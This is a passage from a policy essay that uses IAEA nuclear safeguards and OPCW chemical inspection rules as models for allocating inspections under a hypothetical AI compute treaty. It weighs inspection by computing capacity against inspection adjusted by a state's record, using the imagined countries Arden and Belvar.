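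At a hypothetical plant that separates 800 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1%, *σ* is 8 kg. The alarm threshold is about 13 kg, and a diversion has to reach about 23 kg, nearly three significant quantities, before inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting it. Inspectors could lower the threshold, but they would then have to investigate many more false alarms. In one example from the Office, halving the threshold raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 21%.

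The Office concluded that conventional accounting probably could not detect with high confidence the loss of enough material for one bomb a year at plants processing much more than 100 tonnes of used fuel annually. Japan's plant at Tokai had a capacity of about 90 tonnes, close to that limit, and Japan was building a much larger one at Rokkasho. Cameras, seals and checks on a plant's design make diversion harder, but the Office found it very difficult to say by how much.

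In 2003 a shortfall in the plutonium accounts of Japan's Tokai plant became public. A shortfall can mean that someone has taken plutonium, that some is stuck in the plant, or that the measurements are wrong. Inspectors have to find out which, even in a country with Japan's good reputation. The IAEA also met only 69% of its inspection goals at major facilities worldwide in 1992, down from 81% two years earlier.

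An opponent could reply that all this accounting guards against an unlikely kind of cheating. The Office thought that if a government seeking nuclear weapons came to power in Japan, Germany or Canada, it would probably leave the treaty and build a large arsenal openly. It would have little reason to smuggle out one bomb's worth of material a year while inspectors were visiting. This is a strong argument against frequent visits to ordinary power reactors, but a weaker one against visits to plants that separate plutonium. The Office also warned that if inspections at those plants lapsed and such a government then came to power, the IAEA could find it very hard to re-establish strict safeguards.

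Governments disagreed about how far to reduce inspections. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) reports that Canada's representative to the IAEA wanted the agency to visit power reactors less often once it had credible assurance that a country had no secret activities. Inspectors could then concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. American officials thought it unwise for the IAEA to drop effective inspections before it had tested their replacements. Canada's proposal would have addressed much of Cropsey's complaint while still sending inspectors to Japan's plutonium plants.

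AI chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution, since inspectors can check serial numbers one at a time. Measuring how the chips are used is more like measuring the plutonium. If inspectors could account for Arden's computing only to within 1%, the gap would equal the output of 9,500 H100-equivalents, almost a fifth of Belvar's total computing. Under the efficiency assumptions in MIRI's draft treaty, that would be enough to pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about thirty hours. Arden's honesty makes such a breach less likely, but a small percentage error can still conceal one in a country with that much computing.

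### Later figures

The pattern that Cropsey criticised had begun to change by the mid-1990s. The European Union's nuclear agency, Euratom, has its own inspectors, who were often checking the same plants as the IAEA's. Closer cooperation between the two agencies allowed the IAEA to halve its spending on inspections in the Euratom states. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that reduction but not what share of total inspection spending had gone to those states. Part of the fall in Germany's inspections would therefore reflect less duplication, and is weak evidence of how far the IAEA trusted Germany.

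By July 2005, the IAEA had cut routine inspections at certain kinds of facility in Japan as part of the reforms that followed Iraq. GAO reports that officials expected this to free inspectors for countries where questions remained unanswered. The IAEA needed five years to become confident enough about Japan to make the cuts, because the country's nuclear industry was so large.

Totals are easier to find than shares for individual countries. GAO counted 2,302 inspections at 598 facilities and other locations in 2004, just under four per site. Such counts miss some of the extra attention to suspect states. Between 2003 and 2004, the number of environmental samples (swabs and similar material that laboratories test for nuclear traces) from Iran and Libya rose by about 100. The laboratories fell behind, and a typical sample took two to three months to analyse. More visits to a suspect state may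 overload an inspectorate's laboratory or, for AI, its analysts.

Later comparisons between countries can suggest almost the opposite of Cropsey's. Inspectors have spent far more time in Iran than in France, although France's nuclear industry is far larger. France is a nuclear-weapon state, so the IAEA inspects only part of its industry. At the French reprocessing plant at La Hague, which is even larger than Rokkasho, IAEA safeguards cover only the area where the finished product is stored. The treaty would have kept France's total inspection time low whatever the IAEA thought of its government, so the comparison does not show that the IAEA abandoned capacity as a guide.

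Iran's case shows that a country with a fairly small nuclear industry can receive a lot of inspection. Finding out how much of that was due to its record would require comparing inspection figures, in the same unit and for the same year, with those for Japan or Canada, which accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. If an AI treaty had lighter rules for the United States and China, its inspection figures would be just as easy to misread.

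## The case for judging the state as a whole

A research reactor is more worrying in a country with a hidden plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel than in a country that cannot extract it. Inspectors who visit only the reactor would see no difference between the two. Supporters of state-level judgment therefore want an inspectorate to consider everything it knows about a country before deciding how much to inspect each site. An open country could then receive fewer routine visits than its capacity would suggest, leaving inspectors more time for countries with unanswered questions. The IAEA has been building a system of this kind since its failure in Iraq.

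### From single plants to whole states

For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors checked individual plants but did not search for secret activities elsewhere in a country. In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood, a senior lawyer at the IAEA until 2013, argues that this was only a habit. The governments that drafted the model agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to material the state had reported.

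The IAEA's board confirmed the wider reading between 1991 and 1993, partly through decisions on South Africa and North Korea. Inspectors now had to check that a state's declarations were correct and complete, with nothing left out. Installed capacity indicates how much work it takes to check correctness, but not completeness.

In December 1993 the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to strengthen safeguards against secret activities. Mayhew explains in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* that the IAEA could carry out some of the resulting proposals under existing agreements, and the board let it do so in June 1995. Under the most important of these, staff stopped assessing each plant's results in isolation and began writing evaluation reports on whole countries.

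Other proposals needed new legal powers and became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it tells the IAEA about its uranium mines, its exports of nuclear equipment, its research on producing and reprocessing fuel, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can also visit research centres and other places previously outside safeguards.

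At first this means more work for the IAEA, whose staff have more reports to read, more places to visit and more inconsistencies to resolve. If they find no sign that the state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, the IAEA draws the broader conclusion. According to Mayhew, a first broader conclusion usually takes four to ten years. The IAEA then reviews it every year. By the end of 2020, Libya's for 2019 was the only one it had not renewed.

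A state with the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, which combine the measures available under both agreements and drop some of the routine visits that the older checklists required. Australia was the first to do so, in 2001, and the IAEA presented a general framework to its board in March 2002. A state that opens up therefore faces several years of extra scrutiny before it gets any relief, which may discourage governments that expect to be out of office by then.

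The IAEA first used the name "state-level concept" in its report on safeguards in 2004. In 2010 it announced plans to extend the approach to every state. After Russia and several other governments objected in 2012, member states asked for details. The IAEA's fullest answer is its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014).

At that point 53 states had a "state-level approach", an internal IAEA plan for a single country, and all 53 were under integrated safeguards. For 2022 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 70 states and had 69 of them under integrated safeguards, which come with a state-level approach. So at least 69 states had one by then. The number was probably much higher, because the IAEA had been planning since 2014 to write one for every other state.

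### How the IAEA plans for one state

A separate group of IAEA staff evaluates each state. It starts by collecting information, mostly from the state itself and from IAEA inspections and instruments. Governments send in around 700,000 accounting entries a year, and those with an Additional Protocol add about 2,100 declarations. The groups also use satellite images, scientific papers and information that other governments volunteer.

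Much of the work is cross-checking. A satellite image may show a building missing from the state's site map, or scientists may publish an experiment with nuclear material that the state never reported. Staff also compare reported stocks of depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines use it as shielding. The IAEA says such evaluations have in a number of cases led it to nuclear material and activities that a state should have declared.

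The group then carries out an acquisition path analysis, working out the technically plausible routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. In one of the IAEA's examples, a country has declared a research reactor and a plant that converts uranium from one chemical form to another. One route to plutonium would have four steps:

1. divert uranium from the conversion plant;
2. make it into targets for the reactor at an undeclared workshop;
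3. irradiate the targets in the declared reactor;
4. separate the plutonium at an undeclared plant.

Inspectors who checked only the declared sites might notice the missing uranium or the misuse of the reactor, but they would have no instructions to look for the workshop or the separation plant. The analysis stops at weapons-usable material and does not cover building the bomb or whether the government wants one.

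For each step, the group sets a technical objective of detecting that step if it happens, then ranks the objectives. A step gets higher priority if the state has the skill and equipment for that route, if the material is close to being usable in a weapon, or if several routes depend on it. The group also considers how well inspectors could detect the step.

A long route gives inspectors several chances. If they detect step *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the chances are independent, the probability that they catch the state somewhere along a route of *n* steps is

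*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA's older rulebook, class a detection probability of 50% as medium and 90% as high. Four medium checks along one route give a combined detection probability of 94%, slightly better than a single high one. An inspectorate that plans for the whole state can therefore relax a check at one plant if it has reasonable checks further along the route.

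The calculation is less reassuring when some of the steps are secret. The IAEA sets numerical targets for declared plants but describes its efforts to detect undeclared activities only in general terms, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the chance of finding a hidden workshop. If that chance is zero for both hidden steps in the example, two medium checks at the declared sites give only a 75% chance of detection.

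Next the group chooses measures. The IAEA's example for a route that begins with used reactor fuel is roughly as follows, where a "hot cell" is a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material.

| Step the state would take | What inspectors try to detect | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove used fuel from a declared reactor | Missing fuel assemblies | Accounting checks and inspections |
| Extract plutonium in a research reactor's hot cell | Undeclared reprocessing in the cell | Checks on the cell's design and inspections |
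| Turn the plutonium into metal elsewhere in the country | Undeclared conversion | Open-source information and, under an Additional Protocol, wider access |

The group lists more than one measure for each objective where it can, and compares their costs. For example, a camera that sends images to Vienna may replace a visit, although someone there must then review the images.

An annual plan turns all this into a schedule of activities. Afterwards, staff evaluate whether the planned activities suited the objectives and whether inspectors carried out all of them well enough. If the work fell short, staff may plan more. They also follow up any anomalies with the state.

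Finally, the evaluation group writes a report on the state. A director approves it, an internal committee reviews it, and the Director General takes the committee's advice before reporting the year's conclusions to the board. If a state has an Additional Protocol but questions about undeclared activities remain, the IAEA concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use.

Inspectors can depart most freely from the old checklists in countries with the broader conclusion. In other countries, the IAEA says, inspectors still check declared plants mainly through activities from the Safeguards Criteria, with "some flexibility". Routine inspections would therefore change less in a country like Belvar, which has no broader conclusion, than in a country like Arden.

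### The six state-specific factors

Cooley and Moran's *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* lists the same six factors as the IAEA and discusses what each can change. Cooley once headed the IAEA's planning division for safeguards, so the paper is partly an insider's account.

| Factor | Examples of what counts | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement and latest conclusion | Additional Protocol, broader conclusion | Objectives and priorities, measures, annual plan, evaluation |
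| Nuclear industry and technical capabilities | Plants, material, research, ability to enrich or reprocess | Path analysis, objectives and priorities |
| Technical capabilities of the state's or region's own accounting system | National inspections, quality of measurements | Chances to save effort, such as joint inspections |
| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures there | Remote monitoring, unannounced visits | Choice of measures, frequency and intensity |
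| Cooperation between the state and the IAEA | Punctual reports, access, visas, answers to questions | Focus, frequency and intensity in the annual plan |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Unresolved anomalies, late samples, power cuts | Choice of measures, frequency and intensity, evaluation |

The group considers a state's cooperation late in the process, when it writes the annual plan. Cooley and Moran reason that uncooperative behavior does not alter the physical routes to a bomb, so they leave the objectives and their order of priority unchanged. Such behavior does change the work needed to meet the objectives. For example, inspectors need more days to do the same checks if Belvar keeps them waiting at the gate.

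Officials may be late with reports because they lack staff, legal authority or training, and the IAEA usually begins by offering help rather than with extra inspection. If the state is unwilling to improve, the Director General may inform the board, and inspectors may have to do more checks until cooperation becomes acceptable. The factor also applies to the IAEA's own conduct, including how quickly it sends states inspection results.

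The group considers past experience a step earlier, when it chooses measures, and that experience then affects the annual plan, the inspections and their evaluation. Some of it concerns the state's conduct: if a state always reports on time, inspectors can plan ahead and may make fewer visits, while unresolved anomalies can leave the IAEA unable to meet all its objectives there. But the IAEA's examples also include murky water in fuel ponds, weather that may disrupt electronic equipment, and poor local security, so past experience can change how a country is treated without implying criticism of its government.

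A poor record still influences priorities, because it can keep a state from getting the broader conclusion. A state that has the conclusion may get a longer deadline or a lower target for detecting the loss of used fuel. Cooley and Moran also report that several states with an Additional Protocol lack the conclusion because the IAEA found serious deficiencies in their cooperation.

Political reputation is not on the list, which the IAEA calls exhaustive and says excludes "political or other extraneous considerations". Path analysis also excludes judgments about a state's intentions. David Kay's broader criteria, such as regional tensions and human rights, would be ruled out. Reports that a state was trying to buy centrifuges, like those about Iraq in 1989, could still count as evidence of its technical capabilities. Being able to use such reports is an advantage over a rule that considers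 only a state's compliance record.

Cooley and Moran add that the factors are not for rating or grading states. Multiplying Belvar's capacity by a weight for its record would give it that kind of grade. An inspectorate that followed the IAEA would have to say which objective in Belvar needed more work and why, which would give Belvar something specific to dispute or correct. Following the IAEA would also make the total harder for outsiders to check, because the IAEA keeps each state-level approach as an internal document and discusses only the relevant parts with the state.

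The ceilings often allow much more inspection of a state with a bad record. At an ordinary reactor, inspectors could in principle spend three to five times as long as they normally did, but only if the state agreed, and an uncooperative government is unlikely to agree.

### From four inspections a year to one

Rockwood's Arms Control Association article gives an example of how judging the state as a whole can reduce inspections. A power reactor runs on low-enriched uranium, and inspectors visit it four times a year. If the IAEA can assure itself that the country has no undeclared reprocessing, it can reduce the visits to one a year.

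The visits are quarterly because inspectors have three months to notice missing used fuel. The IAEA set that deadline assuming that any state might be able to reprocess the fuel, perhaps in secret.

Once the IAEA has good evidence that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, that deadline is unnecessarily strict. A government that removed fuel would still have to build or finish a plant before it could use the plutonium, so inspectors can take up to a year to notice the loss.

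In exchange, inspectors take longer to detect missing fuel. If fuel disappears the day after a visit, inspectors discover it three months later under the old schedule and twelve months later under the new one. If it disappears on a random day, the average wait rises from six weeks to six months. The exchange is sound only if preparing a secret plant and extracting the plutonium would take longer than the wait, or if the IAEA would notice the plant in some other way.

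Suppose a country has twenty such reactors and each visit takes three person-days. Quarterly inspections take 240 person-days a year and annual ones take 60, so switching to annual inspections saves the IAEA 180 person-days. The switch saves no time in a country with no reactors, however good that country's record is.

In the IAEA's state-level judgments, good behaviour matters because it helps inspectors establish that a capability is absent. A friendly government that refused to adopt the Additional Protocol could not receive the broader conclusion, and inspectors would still visit its reactors every quarter. This approach is easier to defend than one that simply rewards trustworthy governments.

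An AI inspectorate could copy only part of the nuclear approach. Used nuclear fuel is harmless to other countries until somebody reprocesses it, but a large data centre full of connected AI chips can start a forbidden training run without any other facility. Arden could pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within minutes, and its record shows no missing step that inspectors could rely on to delay it.

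A better parallel would be a country whose chips sit in many small sites without fast connections between them. If inspectors could confirm that the country had no secret networking equipment and no larger sites, they might safely visit less often. Advances in distributed training would weaken that argument, just as a fast, easily hidden method of reprocessing would weaken the nuclear one.

### How much inspection it saves

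In 2014 the IAEA published figures on the effort that three groups of non-nuclear-weapon states received and the nuclear material they held. The last column shows each group's share of the budget divided by its share of the material, which would be 1 for every group under a strictly proportional rule.

| Group of states | Number | Share of material | Share of safeguards budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
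| Integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% | 0.7 |
| Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion | 54 | 2% | About 8% | 4 |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 55 | 2% | More than 20% | More than 10 |

Safeguards spending per unit of material was about fifteen times as high in states without an Additional Protocol as in the 53 states under integrated safeguards. Those 53 included Japan, Germany and Canada, which had accounted for 46% of the budget in 1995. If all 53 together now took about half, the three countries' share had probably fallen a good deal.

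Trust explains only part of these ratios. Inspecting a large store of used fuel costs less per kilogram, because even a small stock needs a visit. The countries without an Additional Protocol also included Iran, which may account for much of their share. The average state under integrated safeguards cost more than the average state in either other group, because it had far more to inspect.

The IAEA also says it aims to save effort within each state, "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another", which is a more modest aim than Cropsey's. But with a fixed budget, time saved in one country can go to another, and officials expected the cuts in Japan to have this effect.

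A regression published in 2024 tries to measure the saving directly, using the IAEA's worldwide totals for 1980 to 2022. In outline, the model is

person-days in a year = *a* + *b* × (states under integrated safeguards) + *c* × (states with an Additional Protocol) + other terms + error.

The other terms cover the amount of nuclear material, the number of facilities, the number of enrichment and reprocessing plants, remote data transmission, voluntary funding and the calendar year. The estimate of *b* is about −176, which means about 176 fewer person-days a year for each additional state under integrated safeguards, and it is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

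A saving of 176 person-days a year per state is too large to take literally. Across 69 states, it would come to about 12,000 person-days a year, close to the roughly 14,000 calendar days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The states under integrated safeguards also include Monaco, Palau and the Holy See, which never had enough to inspect for the IAEA to save 176 days there.

The coefficient for the Additional Protocol is about as large as the one for integrated safeguards and has the opposite sign. A state under integrated safeguards counts in both terms, so the two roughly cancel. On this reading, a state that adopts the protocol gets more inspection for some years, then returns to about its original level once integrated safeguards begin. The IAEA would learn more about the country but would not save much time.

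The results for the number of inspections are even weaker. In the full model, integrated safeguards have no significant effect. This is awkward, because cutting a reactor's visits from four to one ought to show up more clearly in the number of visits than in person-days. In a smaller model that leaves out the main causes of rising workload, integrated safeguards are associated with about ten fewer inspections per state, but that model explains little of the year-to-year variation.

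The result for remote monitoring is another reason for caution. The model links each additional stream of data from cameras and other instruments to about 2.5 more person-days of inspection. With some 1,790 streams in 2022, that would be almost 4,500 extra person-days. But remote monitoring is meant to reduce visits, and the IAEA estimated that it saved about 277 person-days in 2010.

Results like these are common when an analyst regresses one rising total on several others. The amount of nuclear material, the number of protocols and the use of remote monitoring all grew over these decades, as did inspection effort. With only 43 yearly observations, their effects are hard to separate, and a small change in the data can shift the estimated effect from one variable to another. Including the calendar year in the regression controls for steady growth but not for changes in the pace of growth.

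No state was under integrated safeguards before 2001, and the number then climbed steadily. Any other change that slowed the growth of inspection after 2001, such as better instruments or closer work with regional inspectors, could therefore show up in the model as an effect of integrated safeguards. The low *p*-value does not rule this out, since it measures how well the series move together under the model's assumptions.

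Person-days for individual countries would allow a much better test than the published totals do. An analyst could compare the same country before and after it moved to integrated safeguards, alongside similar countries that had not yet moved.

A 2004 estimate of the saving from integrated safeguards is much smaller and easier to believe, at about 5% of all person-days and about 20% of those for reactors and plants that make low-enriched fuel. Five per cent of 14,000 person-days is 700. A more recent estimate of the saving from ending quarterly visits to light-water reactors is similar, at several hundred days a year.

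The two percentages also suggest that a good record saved only a limited amount of inspection effort. If the whole saving came from reactors and low-enriched fuel plants, these accounted for about a quarter of the effort. The other three-quarters would have gone to places where a good record saved little, including the plants that handle plutonium.

Person-days also leave out the work of headquarters staff, who read the declarations, study the satellite images and write an evaluation of every state. Some of the time saved in the field goes to this work instead, and an AI inspectorate would need similar staff before it could safely cut any visits.

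Small savings in a large country can greatly increase inspection of a small one. If an inspectorate saved 5% of Arden's 950 days and was free to use them in Belvar, Belvar's inspection time would rise from 50 days to about 98.

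## The case for a capacity minimum adjusted by record

A treaty could set in advance how much inspection time the inspectorate may move from Arden to Belvar. Each state's installed capacity would determine a minimum number of days, and perhaps a maximum. The number within those limits would depend on the state's record and openness. Governments would keep most of the predictability of a formula, and inspectors could still respond when a state hides a data centre.

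Nuclear safeguards contain parts of this arrangement. Under paragraph 81 of the model agreement, a state that keeps good accounts can be inspected less than a fixed ceiling allows, and states can also earn a reduction through integrated safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer model because it sets a single limit on routine inspections of most of a country's chemical industry, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out.

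### How chemical inspectors choose sites

The Convention groups chemicals by their danger and their legitimate uses. Guidance from the UK government (2016) describes Schedule 1 chemicals as ones that countries have developed or used as weapons and have almost no other purpose. Schedule 2 chemicals could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them, and have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in larger quantities. A fourth class covers factories that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, and some of these factories could switch to making weapons.

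The first four columns below come from the OPCW (2025) report on its work in 2024.

| Class of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

The average Schedule 1 site received about 30 times as many inspector days as the average site in the bottom row.

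Inspectors use the first visit to a Schedule 2 site to help decide how often to return. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, they consider how toxic the chemicals are, how much of them and their ingredients the site stores, how much it can produce and how easily it could switch to making weapons. They also consider what earlier inspections of the site found. No site gets more than two of these visits a year.

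The fourth class has far too many plants for the OPCW to assess the risk of each, so it selects plants to inspect at random by computer. Part IX of the Convention's Verification Annex (*Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lists three factors that should weight the selection: a fair geographical spread, the information the OPCW holds about each site, and proposals by member states.

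The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) turns the first two into a formula. It sorts each state's uninspected plants into three pools by relevance and draws most inspections from the top pool. Within a pool, a state with *n* sites gets two scores:

*g* = 1 + √*n*/2 and *t* = 1 + √*S*/2,

where *S* is the sum of its sites' relevance scores. The chance that the next inspection goes to that state is the average of its share of all states' *g* and its share of all states' *t*. The 1 in each score works as a small built-in minimum, because even a state with a single plant has a reasonable chance of a visit.

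A site's relevance score depends on the number of plants there, how much they make, the type of product, and whether it contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The score also depends on the time since the last inspection. An inspection cuts that part of the score to a tenth of its full value the following year, and it recovers over ten years. None of these factors concerns how the government has behaved.

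The third factor, proposals by states, would have let governments influence where inspectors went. The Convention's members were supposed to agree on a basis for such proposals in the third year after it entered into force. They still had not done so by 2011, so the OPCW left proposals out and called its method interim.

### The cap on visits to one country

Part IX also limits the total number of visits each year to a state's Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants. The limit is three plus 5% of the sites the state has declared in those two classes, or 20, whichever is lower.

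| Declared sites | 3 + 5% of sites | Cap | Most sites visited in a year | Years to visit every site once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% | 50 |

A state with 340 sites reaches the cap of 20, so building more factories does not increase the number of visits it must accept. The United States has reached this cap. Regulations for American companies from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), part of the US Department of Commerce, state that the country will have at most 20 such inspections a year.

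The cap moves inspections from countries with very large chemical industries to countries with smaller ones. When the draw selects more sites in a country than the cap permits, the OPCW gives the extra inspections to the next states in the draw. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), the correlation in 2022 between a state's number of sites and the number the computer selected was 0.98 before the cap and 0.89 after it, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Two regional groups, Asia and the group of Western Europe and others, had about 90% of the sites but 83% of the planned inspections.

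About three-quarters of states with sites to inspect have almost no unvisited sites left, while four or five states will still have many after the others run out. Some governments complain that inspectors return to the same plants too often. In 2019 the OPCW changed its method to make quick return visits less likely, but it could not rule them out.

The draw also picks many sites that matter little. According to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020), the least relevant plants made up 8% of the top pool in 2019 but almost 18% of the plants inspected from it. The built-in minimum is a likely cause. On the geographical score, a country's only plant is about 90 times as likely to be selected as a plant in a country with 1,000. The OPCW concluded that the method only partly achieved its goals. Its later review was more favourable, finding that the most relevant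 sites made up 22% of all sites in 2022 and were due to receive 40% of the inspections.

Even so, some small states go years without a visit. Under OPCW policy, no country should go more than about eight years between inspections, and at least half of the countries with sites to inspect should get a visit each year. The OPCW planned visits to 44 of 79 such countries in 2021 but had not selected eight others for about eight years, according to its *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2022). Those eight had declared only one or two plants each. A guaranteed minimum would need a firmer rule than a weighted draw.

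The Convention is a good precedent for limits but a weaker one for adjusting inspections by record. In Syria's case, the adjustment happened outside the ordinary limits. When Syria first declared its chemical weapons programme, it left out a production plant and four research facilities, among other things. In 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council, on which member governments sit, ordered inspections twice a year at each of two Syrian research sites, with access to every room. By November 2024 inspectors had completed 11 rounds, compared with the roughly 16 that timetable required.

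In 2024 the OPCW spent 820 inspector days on non-routine missions, compared with 2,223 on industry inspections. An AI treaty could also separate the two, allocating routine visits by computing capacity and keeping a second budget for states with unanswered questions.

### Triggers instead of accusations

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari proposed an AI inspectorate that borrows from the OPCW. The proposal came out of the April research event at Uppsala University that also produced Wan and colleagues' score. They used data on 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that inspectors from international bodies relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other.

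Their inspectorate would therefore start with continuous monitoring, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud usage patterns, along with whatever data operators volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit "top-tier facilities", and would visit other sites when the monitoring turned up an anomaly or a member state requested it.

An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another, but a member has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that no member accuses a suspect that has a powerful patron. The OPCW received no request for a challenge inspection in 2024, although 19 issues with Syria's declarations were still unresolved at the end of that year.

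The routine visits would be a minimum based on capacity, and the triggers would add inspections based on what a state's computers are doing. Neither would depend on a government's reputation. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, and this would largely determine where inspectors go.

Suppose Arden has 40 data centres and Belvar has four, and each data centre has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week. Inspectors would make about 21 unnecessary visits a year to Arden and two to Belvar. If a visit takes five inspection days, false alarms would take about 114 of the inspectorate's 1,000 days, nearly all of them in Arden, which has done nothing wrong. Automatic triggers partly bring back allocation by capacity, even though they are neutral, because a country with more data centres has more false alarms.

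If sharing data is voluntary, and Arden shares detailed records while Belvar shares none, Arden's openness brings it extra visits. The treaty could prevent this by making the data compulsory for large sites and treating missing data as an anomaly. Power and export data might also point to a data centre that Belvar has not declared, but inspectors could check it only if the treaty lets them visit undeclared sites.

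### Choosing the limits

With two states, one number is enough to show how much freedom the assessors have. Suppose each state is guaranteed some fraction of the inspection days it would get under a strictly proportional split.

| Guaranteed share of proportional days | Arden's minimum | Most that Belvar can get |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 145 |
| 80% | 760 | 240 |
| 50% | 475 | 525 |

Giving Belvar's capacity five times the weight of Arden's produced 208 days for Belvar, which an 80% guarantee would permit but a 90% guarantee would not. A 50% guarantee would barely restrain the assessors. With more than two states, the treaty would also need a maximum for each state, because otherwise the assessors could give all the days they cut from other states to a single government they disliked.

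The cap on chemical inspections would be a poor model for AI. It would allow five visits a year to Arden's 40 data centres and three visits to Belvar's 4 data centres, although Arden has 19 times as many chips. A cap on inspection days that rises with capacity would work better.

Minimums also take up part of the inspection budget. Visiting each of the 80 states with industrial sites once a year would take a third of the 241 inspections the OPCW made annually before the pandemic, and 40% of the 200 it made in 2024. When a budget shrinks, the cuts fall on the flexible visits because the others are guaranteed. In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India noted that the OPCW planned only 210 industry inspections for 2026 and urged it to carry out 241 in 2027.

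A reduction should depend on things that inspectors can check, such as complete declarations, prompt access and an unbroken flow of monitoring data. The tests should also distinguish poor paperwork from concealment. In 2024, 102 states sent the OPCW their annual declarations of past activities, but only 76 did so on time. After 108 of that year's 200 industry inspections, inspectors recommended adding information to a declaration, but only 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. If states lost their reductions over every late form or missing detail, few would keep them. Failures like Belvar's two undeclared data centres are rarer and much more serious.

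Most people would want a state to earn a reduction slowly and lose it quickly, but a large state's reduction is hard to reverse quickly. If Arden has earned a 20% reduction, the inspectorate has 190 days to use elsewhere. If inspectors then find a hidden data centre in Arden, they need those 190 days, nearly a fifth of their total, back immediately and must take them from other countries or from a reserve. Smaller reductions for the largest states would reduce this difficulty but save less time.

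Reductions could also expire every two years unless the inspectorate renews them. Arden would then return to its full share of inspections by default, without any government having to propose punishing it. But renewal can become routine, and the IAEA has very rarely declined to renew a broader conclusion.

An AI treaty would also have to specify who decides on changes to a state's allocation. According to an analysis from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, the IAEA's board took until the end of 2005 to find that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, though this had been obvious for over three years. Governments were trying to negotiate with Iran in the meantime. If the AI treaty's council of governments had to approve each change by consensus, one ally on the council could block a change to Belvar's allocation. The treaty could instead let the inspectorate's staff change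 allocations within the limits, and give the council a month to overturn a change by a large majority.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of state-level judgment can object that a high minimum brings back the pattern Cropsey complained about. With a 90% guarantee, the inspectorate must spend at least 855 of its 1,000 days in Arden, whatever it learns about Belvar. The OPCW's experience partly supports this objection, since its built-in minimum seems to send inspectors to plants of little relevance.

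The best reply is to set the minimum by type of site. The OPCW inspects a much larger share of Schedule 1 sites than of ordinary factories. An AI inspectorate could similarly guarantee frequent visits to clusters suited to training and use the flexible part of its budget for most other data centres. A high minimum for large clusters is also easier to defend than quarterly visits to power reactors, because a country can use a cluster to break the treaty without needing a second facility.

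People who favour capacity alone can object that any adjustment lets politics influence inspections again. Russia and other governments have made this complaint about the IAEA, fearing subjective judgments by its staff and conclusions drawn from forged information. In response, the Belfer Center analysis argues that information helps the IAEA set priorities and choose places to visit, but does not replace inspection. If a tip about a particular building is false, the state can let inspectors in to check.

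That answers the worry about forgery better than the worry about bias, because a biased inspectorate might never follow up tips about a friendly state. Limits reduce the harm that bias can do. With a 90% guarantee, hostile assessors could raise Belvar's inspection from 50 days to at most 145. Belvar would still object that this is nearly three times its share and visible to everyone, and its diplomats would press for a narrower range when the treaty came up for review.

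The chemical treaty's members postponed a similar argument. They did not agree on how governments could propose sites, and the OPCW went ahead with the two factors it could apply. An AI inspectorate could likewise begin by allocating inspections by capacity while governments negotiate over what earns a reduction. Those negotiations might take a long time. The OPCW was still calling its 2011 method interim in 2023.

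## Whether compute or a state's record can be measured well enough

An inspectorate that starts with computing capacity and later adds a state's record needs usable measures of both. Counting chips is easier than judging a state's good faith. But a chip count is a sensible basis for sending inspectors only if it predicts what a country could do with its chips, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### How well chips predict capability

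Developers of the most capable models lead mostly because they use more computing power. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while improvements that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A country with few chips cannot match that growth, so computing capacity is a fairly good guide to which countries could build the next leading model.

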